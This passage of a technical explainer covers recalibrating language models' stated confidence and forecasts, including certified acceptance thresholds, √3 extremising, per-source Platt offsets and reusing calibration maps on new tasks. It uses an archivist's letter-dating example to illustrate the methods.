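| 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 13 | 4 |
| 200 | 30 | 12 |

These numbers apply only to a threshold fixed in advance. An archivist who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best one has 20 chances to get a lucky result. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. Each bound then fails at most 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of the 20 fails is at most 5%. For 30 letters with no errors, the limit rises to 1 − 0.0025^(1/30) = 18%.

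The archive's own results are much weaker. The model stated 100% confidence for 30 letters and got six wrong, which gives an upper bound of 36% on the error rate at that level. Correcting for the choice among six stated levels raises the bound to 43%, slightly above the 42% error rate from accepting every letter. The archivist therefore has no guarantee that the model's most confident answers are more accurate than the rest.

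Another approach is to choose the threshold on one set of answers and check it once on another set, with no correction for the number of thresholds tried. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses both approaches for a system that decides which solutions to mathematics problems to accept. The separate check leaves fewer answers for calculating the bound. If the archivist splits the test letters in half and 15 error-free letters remain above the threshold, the bound is 18%, the same as for 30 letters and 20 candidate thresholds. With only six candidates, the corrected bound on all 30 letters is 15%, so keeping the data together is better when a model states few distinct percentages.

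Shen applied the corrected bound to the eleven small models and two question sets, with 200 calibration questions per set. The candidate thresholds were the distinct percentages that each model stated. Shen could use the same 200 answers to fit the Platt map and choose the threshold, because a strictly increasing map doesn't change which answers lie above each candidate. At a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a certified threshold.

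| Model and questions | Error rate on all answers | Coverage | Error rate on accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The accepted answers on the test questions stayed well within the limit in all three cases. In the first two, the model was accurate enough that almost every answer could be accepted, so the threshold had little effect. TruthfulQA was the only case where the limit was met mainly by using the stated percentages to choose which answers to accept. The certified threshold there was a corrected probability of 70.2%, which is below 80% because the limit applies to the accepted answers as a group. One wrong answer with a stated 90% was corrected to 69.6%, so it went to a person.

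An accurate model can fail to get a certificate. Gemma 3 12B had an error rate of 10.8% on the ARC test questions, but Shen's procedure gave it no threshold. If a model states 20 distinct percentages, about the average in Shen's study, the procedure can accept all 200 calibration answers under a 20% error limit only if 24 or fewer are wrong. A model with Gemma's error rate would get about 22 wrong, so a slightly unlucky sample is enough to make it fail.

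At a limit of 10%, none of the 22 combinations received a certified threshold. With all 200 answers accepted, certification at that limit allows at most eight errors, or 4%, but even the most accurate model was wrong on 8.2% of the test questions. A stricter threshold would help only if the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones well, and the highest AUROC in the study was 0.66. A larger calibration set would narrow the gap between the observed error rate and the bound, but it would not improve that separation.

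The guarantee also assumes that later answers come from the same mix of questions as the calibration set, so a threshold certified on one task doesn't carry over to another. Letters from the same bundle may share mistakes, so the archivist could draw one letter per bundle for the test, or treat the bound as optimistic.

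## Correcting forecasts of future events

The archivist's percentages are for answers that are already right or wrong. A model can also estimate the chance of a future event, such as the city council renewing the archive's grant by June, but nobody can grade that estimate until June. The same measures apply, with "the event happened" in place of "the answer was right".

The confidence a model states in an answer is mostly above 50%, so a correction usually lowers it. A forecast can fall anywhere on the scale, and a forecast of 10% is as confident as one of 90%. Forecasts are overconfident if they are too far from 50%, and underconfident, or hedged, if they are too close to it. Correcting hedged forecasts means moving them away from 50%, which forecasting researchers call *extremising*.

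### Multiplying the logit by √3

The simplest extremising map multiplies the logit by a constant greater than 1. This is Platt scaling with b = 0, or temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. A popular constant is √3, about 1.73, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.58. For example, a forecast of 70% has a logit of 0.85. Multiplying that by 1.73 gives 1.47, which converts back to 81%.

| Stated forecast | After multiplying the logit by √3 | Lowers the Brier score if such events happen more often than |
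|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | – |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |

The last column is the midpoint between the first two. Moving a forecast lowers its expected squared error only if the true frequency is closer to the new value than to the old one. Forecasts below 50% mirror those above it, so 30% becomes 19%.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, independently search the news and each state a probability. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements between the copies and searches further to settle them. Finally, the system multiplies the forecast's logit by √3, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining experts' forecasts.

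Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge, probably because they are tuned with human feedback. In one of their two examples, a model estimated a 98% chance that a 2009 swimming world record would still stand a month later, then cut this to 97% to allow for unknown risks. The other example is weaker, because the model forecast a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, almost the same as the historical rate of 61%. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

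Better evidence comes from 498 questions in ForecastBench, a public set of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and data series such as share prices. The mean of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast. The table shows the score after each correction, for each source of its parameters.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the other questions | Fitted on a different benchmark |
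|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremising the mean logit | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Every correction improved on 0.1140, including those fitted elsewhere. The fixed constant did almost as well as a fitted one, although the best constant for this system was higher, at 2.27. Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling, as one would expect when fitting a step function with many steps to 498 outcomes.

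Scaling by √3 alone may improve the score less than the table suggests. Alur and colleagues describe 0.1076 as the score for Platt scaling of the plain mean, but they give the same score for the full system, which includes the supervisor. The supervisor lowered the score to 0.1125 without any scaling, so up to 0.0015 of the 0.0064 improvement may come from its extra searches.

### Why an average is too cautious

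Averaging can make forecasts too cautious even if no single forecaster hedges, partly because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the true chance is 95% and two forecasters say 99% and 80%. Their errors are about equal on the logit scale, and the mean logit converts back to about 95%. The mean of the percentages is 89.5%, because the higher forecast could exceed the true chance by at most five points.

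Forecasters may also have different evidence. Suppose two copies of a model start at 50%, and each finds a different article that multiplies the odds by 4, so each states 80%. Someone who had read both articles would multiply the odds by 16 and state 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%. If both copies had found the same article, 80% would be correct. The right amount of stretching therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which a fixed constant can't take into account.

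Human forecasts show the same effect. Alur and colleagues also stretched the median forecasts of groups of about eight superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and found that the best constant was 1.72. Part of the correction therefore seems to be needed for pooled forecasts in general, not just those from language models.

If a program records failed runs as 50%, they also pull the combined forecast toward 50%. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, calculates that when one run in five fails and the others give 95%, the mean of the percentages falls by about 9 points. Averaging the logits and converting the result back to a percentage gives a drop of only about 4 points. Dropping the failed run avoids the problem.

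Averaging is still worth doing, because the squared error of the mean forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts (Murphy gives the standard proof). But if the mean is on the wrong side of 50%, stretching it further from 50% makes it worse. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs estimated the chance that a map website would adopt the name "Gulf of America" by a deadline. Their mean was 57%, and the site did not adopt the name. Multiplying the logit by √3 would have raised the forecast to 62%.

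### Forecasts that were too bold

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, found that stated forecasts were overconfident rather than hedged, as did several earlier studies they cite. They collected 11,355 resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They fitted the standard maps on questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested them on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

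| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Mean of three forecasts | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.736 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Human forecasters | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression removed about two thirds of the calibration error and left the ranking almost unchanged. Because 83% of the test events did not happen, a baseline that gives every event a 17% chance would have a Brier score of 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141, which is better than Claude's stated forecasts but worse than the corrected ones.

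Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, is a one-billion-parameter language model that takes the question and the stated forecast as input. It outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, and the mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast. They trained it on the outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts for each question. Because it uses the question, it can give different probabilities to two events with the same stated forecast, which is how it raised the AUROC. The gain is small compared with the gap between Claude and the human forecasters. Part of that gap may come from later information, since the human data for Polymarket questions include prices up to the market's close.

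The two standard maps performed differently for some models. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the Brier score was 0.185 before recalibration, 0.151 with Platt scaling and 0.141 with isotonic regression. Dai and colleagues used the version of Platt scaling that takes the raw probability as input, and the limited range of curves it can fit may explain the difference.

The maps also failed when Dai and colleagues applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market with a different mix of subjects. For Qwen3-32B, the ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.148 with Platt scaling and to 0.141 with isotonic regression, and both maps made the Brier score worse. One likely cause is that the share of events that happen differs between the sites. A map fitted where most events do not happen lowers forecasts, which makes them less accurate where events happen more often.

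### The same constant on another system

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried the √3 correction on a newer forecasting system. The correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Alur worked on both studies, and both used ForecastBench, but the systems and questions differed.

| | AIA Forecaster | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
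| Forecast before correction | Mean of ten runs | One run |
| Questions | 498 from July 2024 | 1,587 from May to July 2026 |
| Brier score before correction | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after √3 | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

The number of runs is probably the most important difference. Averaging several runs pulls forecasts toward 50%, but a single forecast has no such pull to undo, and stretching it also enlarges its random error. One passage by Yuan and colleagues calls the input to the correction an ensemble mean, but it was a single run, since its starting score of 0.1517 is the score of one run and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. They don't report the effect of applying √3 to that mean, so it might have helped there.

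The prompt also differed. It instructed GPT-5.1 to be well calibrated and warned that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. By itself, such a warning should make a model hedge more, which would make stretching more helpful, so the warning is an unlikely cause of the failure. The questions are a more likely cause. Yuan and colleagues also tried multiplying every probability by a single factor below 1, which moves all the forecasts toward zero, and this improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.1498. The forecasts were apparently a little too high overall, and stretching can't correct that because it leaves 50% fixed.

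Stretching also made related forecasts less consistent. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and, asked separately, 55% to the event not happening, for a total of 115%. Multiplying both logits by √3 gives 67% and 59%, for a total of 126%. Across all pairs of forecasts for an event and its opposite, the average squared difference between the total and 100% rose by 61%.

Someone with a few hundred resolved questions should therefore fit the constant on forecasts from the system they will use, made with the same number of runs. The fitted value can be below 1, which moves forecasts toward 50%, whereas a fixed √3 always moves them away from 50%.

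### An offset for each source

ForecastBench takes its questions from nine sources, and the model's errors differ between them. Murphy reports overconfidence on questions from Polymarket and underconfidence on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. A separate Platt curve for each source would need many resolved questions from every one. Murphy's alternative, called hierarchical Platt scaling, uses one slope and one intercept for all the sources and adds an *offset* δ for each:

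corrected probability = σ(ax + b + δₛ)

Here x is the logit of the forecast and s is its source. An offset of −0.5 multiplies the odds of every forecast from that source by 0.61, so a forecast that would have been 50% becomes 38%. The fit minimises log loss plus the sum of the squared offsets. This penalty keeps the offset near zero for a source with few resolved questions, so its forecasts are corrected with almost the shared curve. When a source has many resolved questions, its offset depends mostly on their outcomes.

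An offset works for a question source if the forecasts for its questions are all too high or all too low. It can't correct overconfidence on both sides of 50%, which requires changing the slope. A source can also be too broad a group for one offset. According to Murphy, questions built from Wikipedia almost always resolve "yes" if they ask whether a swimming record will still stand, and "no" if they ask whether a certain vaccine will exist.

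The measured gains are small. Murphy uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. At a Brier score of 0.10, a one-point gain on the index lowers the Brier score by about 0.006. For the open model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points when the model did not see the market's price, and Platt scaling with offsets added 1.80. When the model saw the price, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain.

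### When one question falls on both sides of the split

Even these gains may be overstated because of how Murphy tested the maps. The procedure left out one forecast at a time, but ForecastBench often includes the same question for several dates. In Murphy's test set, 200 questions about data series produced 591 outcomes. For example, a question might be whether a share price will be higher than today's in 7, 30 and 90 days. If the price jumps on the third day and stays up, all three answers are "yes". When the procedure leaves out the 30-day forecast, the other two stay in the data used to fit the map. They raise the offset for share prices, which improves the score on the 30-day forecast.

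Murphy acknowledges this leak. Offsets are especially exposed to it because a few linked outcomes can make up much of a small source. The remedy is to keep all forecasts on a question on the same side of the split, as the archivist did with repeated replies about a letter. This includes forecasts made on different days, since Murphy's 400 test questions included only 355 distinct ones.

Data for recalibrating forecasts also need to be split by time. A surprise rise in interest rates can decide dozens of questions about bonds and shares at once, and a recalibration map fitted on some of them would look better than it is when tested on the others. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) avoids this by replaying 4,974 questions in date order and fitting the map for each forecast only on outcomes already known on that date. The fit uses only earlier forecasts that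 the system made without knowing their outcomes, and the map leaves forecasts unchanged until 150 of these have resolved.

Outcomes can also leak into forecasts when a model searches the web for news about a past question. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date, often because a page had changed since its publication. Removing every suspicious result changed their Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when they used the open model gpt-oss-120b, 17% of searches returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. A recalibration map fitted on such forecasts would probably push confidence on live questions too far toward 0% or 100%, because a model that has seen the outcome and still states 90% is right nearly every time.

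## Reusing a map on a new task

The archivist now wants the same model to date 5,000 photographs. Grading photographs by hand is slow, so the archivist could reuse the Platt curve already fitted to the letters. That curve turns a stated 90% into 57%, because the model was right on about 57% of the letters where it stated 90%. The curve's only input is the stated percentage, so every photograph at 90% would also get 57%, whether the model dates 30% or 85% of those photographs correctly.

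Reusing the curve can't change the order of the photographs, because an increasing map preserves order on any task. But the order may be more or less informative than it was for letters. When Afrin and Shihab compared eight tasks, the AUROC of the same model's percentages differed by 0.12 on average between tasks.

### How a new task can differ

The mix of questions may change. Suppose that 40 of the 60 letters stated at 90% have a postmark, and the model dates 28 of them correctly (70%). It also correctly dates 8 of the 20 without a postmark (40%), for a total of 36 out of 60, the observed 60%. In another collection, only a third of the letters at this level have a postmark. The model is as good as before on each kind of letter, but its accuracy at a stated 90% falls to (20 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.4) / 60 = 50%. A new mix does no harm if both kinds of letter have the same accuracy at each stated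 level, because then it changes only how many letters get each percentage.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) describe a real case of hidden differences. They predicted whether a Qwen model's answers were right and corrected the predictions topic by topic. Among answers to computer security questions with a predicted 70–80% chance of being right, the mean prediction was 76.1% and the accuracy 74.7%, so the predictions looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% on the rest. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the less accurate group. If that share rose to 80% in a new set of questions, accuracy would drop to about 58% with the predictions unchanged.

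One remedy is to correct the predictions within groups of answers as well as overall. The groups are based on topic and on features of the reasoning. Compared with correcting by topic alone, this lowered the Brier score on new answers by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. The groups help with a new mix of answers only if accuracy within each group stays the same, and forming them requires access to the model's reasoning.

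A second possibility is that only the overall accuracy changes. The model spreads its percentages over right answers as it did before, and likewise over wrong answers, but it gets more of the questions right. The odds that an answer at a given stated level is right are

(share of right answers at that level / share of wrong answers at that level) × (accuracy / (1 − accuracy)).

Only the last factor changes, so the odds at every level change by the same multiple, and the accuracy on the new task is the only new number needed to adjust the map. If accuracy is 58% on letters and 75% on photographs, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1.38 to 3, a multiple of 2.17. In the Platt formula, the slope stays at 0.54 and b rises by ln 2.17 = 0.78, from −0.89 to −0.11. A stated 90% then becomes 75% instead of 57%.

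In the hardest case, a stated percentage no longer means what it did on the old task. Suppose a clerk copied a collection of old letters in the 1890s, and the scans look like ordinary letters from that decade. The model still states 90% but is now nearly always wrong. A new mix of familiar letters or a single change in the odds can't explain this, so the archivist has to grade the model's answers on some of the copies. The percentages alone don't show which of these changes has occurred.

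### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

A map can fail on a new task even if the task looks the same from outside. In an example from Afrin and Shihab, a model states 25% on half of its answers and 75% on the other half. Both percentages are exactly right on the original task, so the best map leaves them unchanged.

| | Original task | New task A | New task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a stated 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
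| Accuracy at a stated 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both new tasks have the same accuracy and distribution of percentages as the original, but the same map is perfect on task A and off by 50 points on every answer to task B. Task B is an extreme case, because the model is right less often when it states the higher percentage. A milder case is plausible, in which the model's percentages are unrelated to correctness. Accuracy would then be 50% at both levels and the calibration error would be 0.25, while overall accuracy and the distribution of percentages would still match the original task.

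Ungraded answers from the new task aren't enough to correct the percentages either. Suppose the model gives the same percentage to every question in the new task, and either 25% or 75% of its answers are right. Without grades, the data are identical in both cases, so any procedure must produce the same corrected probability q. Its errors in the two cases are |q − 0.25| and |q − 0.75|, which add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Choosing q = 0.5 minimizes the worst-case error, with an error of 0.25 in both cases.

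This proof rules out a guarantee without assumptions. Methods that use ungraded answers can still work, but each relies on some assumption about how correctness relates to what a user can observe.

### 448 transfers

Afrin and Shihab tested how often reused maps fail. The percentages came from models acting as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a small Qwen model's answer, and stated the probability that the Qwen model's answer was correct. The answers came from eight tasks, with 40 from each: grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, questions about a passage, two sets of yes-or-no questions, summaries, computer code and TruthfulQA.

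For each of eight open judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, they fitted maps on 24 answers from one task and tested them on 24 answers from another. With eight judges and eight original tasks, each paired with seven new tasks, there were 448 transfers. They also fitted maps on the new task's other 16 answers. The table gives the mean Brier score on the new task and the share of transfers in which the map did worse than the stated percentages.

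| Map | Fitted on | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Beta | One other task | 0.368 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature | Seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

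Every map improved the average score, but that score was very poor to begin with. Stating 50% for every answer scores exactly 0.25, and only one row of the table beats that. The maps mostly corrected extreme overconfidence, and these results are weak evidence that the adjusted percentages were informative.

The maps rank in the opposite order from Shen's results within a single task, where Platt scaling was far better than temperature scaling for weak models. Temperature scaling can't move a percentage across 50%, so it is a poor choice for a weak model on a known task but a cautious one on an unknown task. Platt scaling also carries over the accuracy of the task it was fitted to, and the nearly flat curves, about a fifth of those in this study, carry over almost nothing else. A flat curve from a task with 10% accuracy gives every answer 10%, so if the model is right 80% of the time on the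 new task, its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.65.

The 448 transfers reuse the same answers many times, so they provide much less evidence than 448 independent transfers would. The 95% interval for Platt scaling's 34% runs from 18% to 48%, and the intervals for the two temperature rows, at 13% and 9%, overlap almost completely. The main pattern also held in other checks. When the researchers repeated the study on answers from a small Llama model, source-fitted Platt scaling did harm in 24% of transfers, source-fitted temperature scaling in 8%, and a temperature fitted on 16 new answers in 5%. Under ten random splits of the original data, a temperature fitted on the new task always had the best average or tied for it.

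Reused maps worked less well for stronger judges. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started from a better Brier score, 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on the source task raised it by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of the transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Reused Platt curves raised its score by 0.052, and curves fitted on 16 new answers lowered it by 0.052 and did no harm in any transfer. Claude was the only judge of its class and was tested in only 56 transfers. Still, when a model's percentages are already fairly good, correcting its overconfidence helps less, and a map from the wrong task does as much harm as before.

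The judges' situation also differs from the archivist's. They had the reference answer when they rated another model's answer, so their percentages partly measure how well they compare two texts.

### The accuracy gap as a warning

If the model is much less accurate on photographs than on letters, the old curve is probably wrong for photographs. The calibration error on any task is at least the difference between the mean corrected probability and the accuracy. Suppose the model is right 58% of the time on letters and 35% of the time on photographs, while the curve's mean output is 58% on letters and 55% on photographs. Accuracy falls by 23 points but the mean output falls by only 3, so the calibration error on photographs is at least 20 points.

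An accuracy gap can warn against reusing a map, but the lack of one doesn't show that reuse is safe, because the counterexample above has no gap. Measuring the gap also requires graded photographs. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The correlation fell to 0.09 on the Llama model's answers. They measured the gap on different answers from those used to score the map. Using the same answers for both would have given a correlation of 0.44, so an archivist who measures both on the same photographs would overestimate how well the gap predicts the change in Brier score.

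The Brier score of the uncorrected percentages on the 16 new answers was a better predictor of how well the transferred maps did on the other answers. In both sets of answers, the maps did worse when this score was higher.

Afrin and Shihab also turned the lower bound into a formal test that rejects a map when its error on the new task must exceed a chosen tolerance. To allow for chance, the test subtracts six margins of error. With 16 graded answers per task, each margin is at least 0.44, so the six total more than 2.6. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so the test can never reject a map. In simulations with a tolerance of 10 points, it detected none of the bad maps with 256 graded answers per task and 13% of them with 1,024, which is enough to fit a new map instead.

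### Weighting the old answers

When only the mix of questions changes, there is a way to correct for it without new grades. *Importance weighting* counts each old answer in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the new task:

average loss on the new task = average over old answers of (weight × loss).

In the postmark example, letters with a postmark fall from two thirds to one third of those stated at 90%, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Letters without one rise from one third to two thirds, so each gets a weight of 2. The weighted accuracy is (28 × 0.5 + 8 × 2) / (40 × 0.5 + 20 × 2) = 30/60 = 50%, which is the accuracy in the new collection. The method requires that each kind of letter has the same accuracy in both collections, and that every kind in the new collection also occurs in the old one.

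With real questions, the kinds have no labels, so researchers train a program to tell old questions from new ones and calculate the weights from its predictions. Afrin and Shihab first tested their version on an artificial change in the mix of questions, where weighting should help. It lowered the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as the 0.257 from exact weights. On the real tasks, the score was 0.362 with or without weights. The program could usually tell old questions from new ones perfectly, so no old question resembled the new ones enough to deserve extra weight.

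Weighting can also leave too little data. Dey and colleagues estimated that 500 weighted questions were worth about 200 equally weighted ones when the new questions differed from the old only in being harder, and between 8 and 46 when the task or subject changed. Weighting letters by decade or language may therefore help the archivist move from one family's correspondence to another's, but it can't help with photographs.

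A similar method handles a change in overall accuracy by estimating the new accuracy from the distribution of the ungraded percentages and adjusting the Platt curve to match. In an artificial test where only accuracy had changed, this lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while adjusting with the true accuracy lowered it to 0.173. On the 448 real transfers, adjusting with the estimated accuracy did more harm than any other method, raising the mean Brier score by 0.023 and doing worse than the stated percentages in 49% of cases. Real tasks differ in more than overall accuracy, but the method assumes that every difference in the percentages comes from a change in accuracy.

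### Thresholds that broke their budget

A reused threshold can fail in the same way as a reused map. Shen took thresholds chosen to keep the error rate within 20% on ARC-Challenge, the grade-school science questions, and applied them to the same models' stated percentages on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
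|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.1% | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50.7% | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 41.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

In four of the five cases, the threshold accepted nearly every answer. Most of these models answered ARC well enough to need almost no filtering, and they stated similarly high percentages on TruthfulQA, where they were wrong far more often. The error rate among accepted answers was therefore close to the model's overall error rate. Certified thresholds have the same weakness, because their guarantee assumes the questions come from the same source as the calibration set.

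Shen also fitted a separate temperature for each task before applying the threshold. For Gemma3-12B, this cut the excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, at 35% coverage. It made no real difference for the two Qwen models and Llama3.1-8B, and it left Gemma3-4B with no answers above the threshold. Llama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.52, so no temperature could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

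The same stated confidence can need very different corrections on different tasks. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which turned a stated 90% into 91% on ARC and 56% on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations of model and task where a temperature could work at all, mean ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for everything, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per combination. A map borrowed from other models on the same task therefore also helped little.

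A map fitted on other tasks can also worsen decisions while improving the average Brier score. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on pooled answers from other tasks. They accepted answers with a corrected probability of at least 50% and sent the rest to review, counting a loss of 0.5 for each reviewed answer. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the mean loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Reviewing every answer would have given a mean loss of 0.5.

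The size of this increase is doubtful. A 50% threshold is right if accepting a wrong answer costs 1 and reviewing an answer costs 0.5. Reviewing 63% of the answers then costs 0.315, and the accepted 37% can add at most 0.37, so the total can't exceed 0.685. Either the calculation used a higher cost for wrong answers or one of the figures is wrong. The drop in coverage is easier to explain, because a map from tasks with low accuracy pushes most percentages below the threshold.

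### From easy questions to hard ones, and back

Transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other. Ma and colleagues showed this for mathematical question answering, using the grade-school problems of GSM8K and a harder set called GSMHard. Their confidence scores came from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, not from stated percentages. The table shows the results for isotonic regression.

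| Model | Map fitted on | Tested on | ECE, no map | ECE, borrowed map | ECE, map from the tested set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Easier set | Harder set | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harder set | Easier set | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3 4B | Easier set | Harder set | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 4B | Harder set | Easier set | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

Difficulty probably explains the pattern. Both models were overconfident on both sets, but much more so on the harder one. A map from the easier set therefore lowers confidences too little on harder questions, and a map from the harder set lowers them too much on easier ones. Platt scaling gave the same pattern for Llama but not for Qwen, where a map from the harder set slightly improved the ECE on the easier one.

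A map from easier material improves the ECE but still leaves the percentages too high, so the archivist accepts wrong dates without review. A map from harder material makes them too low, so the archivist does extra reviews but misses fewer errors. If a wrong year is much worse than an extra review, an archivist who must borrow a map may prefer one from harder material, even though its ECE is worse.

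### Training a probe on the old task

Dey and colleagues have a method that uses graded answers from the old task and ungraded answers from the new one:

1. Train a *probe*, a program that predicts from more information than the confidence score whether an answer is right, on graded answers from the old task.
2. Run the probe on ungraded answers from the new task.
3. Fit isotonic regression from the confidence score to the probe's predictions, in place of grades.

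Applying the finished map takes only the confidence score, so the probe can be slow or need a lot of compute. The probe can also be wrong about individual answers, as long as its predictions average to the true accuracy at each confidence level. Suppose that in the second collection of letters, a third of those stated at 90% have a postmark. The probe predicts 80% for letters with a postmark and 35% for the rest, while the true figures are 70% and 40%. The probe's average is (80 + 2 × 35) / 3 = 50%, which matches the true accuracy at that level, so the map is still correct.

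Dey and colleagues prove that, apart from the error of fitting the map on limited data, the map's error depends only on the probe's average error at each score. In a simulation, they compared three probes with equal squared error. Two made mistakes that cancelled out at each score, and the maps fitted to their predictions were almost perfect. The third was always 8 points too high, and so was its map, however many ungraded answers they added.

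Their tests on real answers used 500 graded questions from the old task and 500 ungraded ones from the new task. The table shows the squared error on the new task for two kinds of change.

| Change of task | Model | No map | Isotonic map from old grades | Map from the probe | Isotonic map from 250 new graded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school to competition mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
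| Grade-school to competition mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| General knowledge and history to science | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.325 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| General knowledge and history to science | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.253 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.113 |

The probe's map beat the map from old grades in every row and nearly matched a map fitted on new grades. It also avoided the harm in the second row, where the map from old grades was worse than no map.

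These gains may not carry over to stated percentages, because the confidence scores were token probabilities and the probes read the model's internal values, which users with only text access can't see. The gains also depend on the probe. With a simpler one, doubling the graded questions from the old task raised Llama's squared error on competition mathematics from 0.235 to 0.249, slightly worse than using no map. Users can't detect this from ungraded answers.

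A second model pass can replace the probe, but with less benefit. Dey and colleagues had the Qwen model judge whether its own mathematics answers were true or false, corrected this verifier score with grades from easier problems, and fitted the map to the corrected score. The map lowered the squared error from 0.213 to 0.197, but a Platt map carried over from the easier problems did as well, at 0.196. The corrected verifier score itself had a squared error of 0.155. The extra pass took only about 0.4% of the time needed to generate an answer, so it makes more sense to run it on every answer than to use it only for fitting a map.

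### Pooling tasks and grading a few new answers

Someone with graded answers from several earlier tasks can pool them. Afrin and Shihab found that a temperature fitted on seven tasks had a better mean Brier score on the eighth than one fitted on a single task (0.251 against 0.267), though it did harm slightly more often (in 17% of transfers against 13%). On the Llama model's answers, the rates of harm were 9% and 8%. Pooling averages out what is peculiar to each task, so it suits a new task that resembles the average of the old ones.

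Fitting a map to 16 graded answers from the new task beat every borrowed map on average. With so few answers, a one-parameter map is the natural choice, and temperature scaling had the best results in the study. But temperature scaling can't fully correct the percentages if the model is right less than half the time on photographs for which it states more than 50%.

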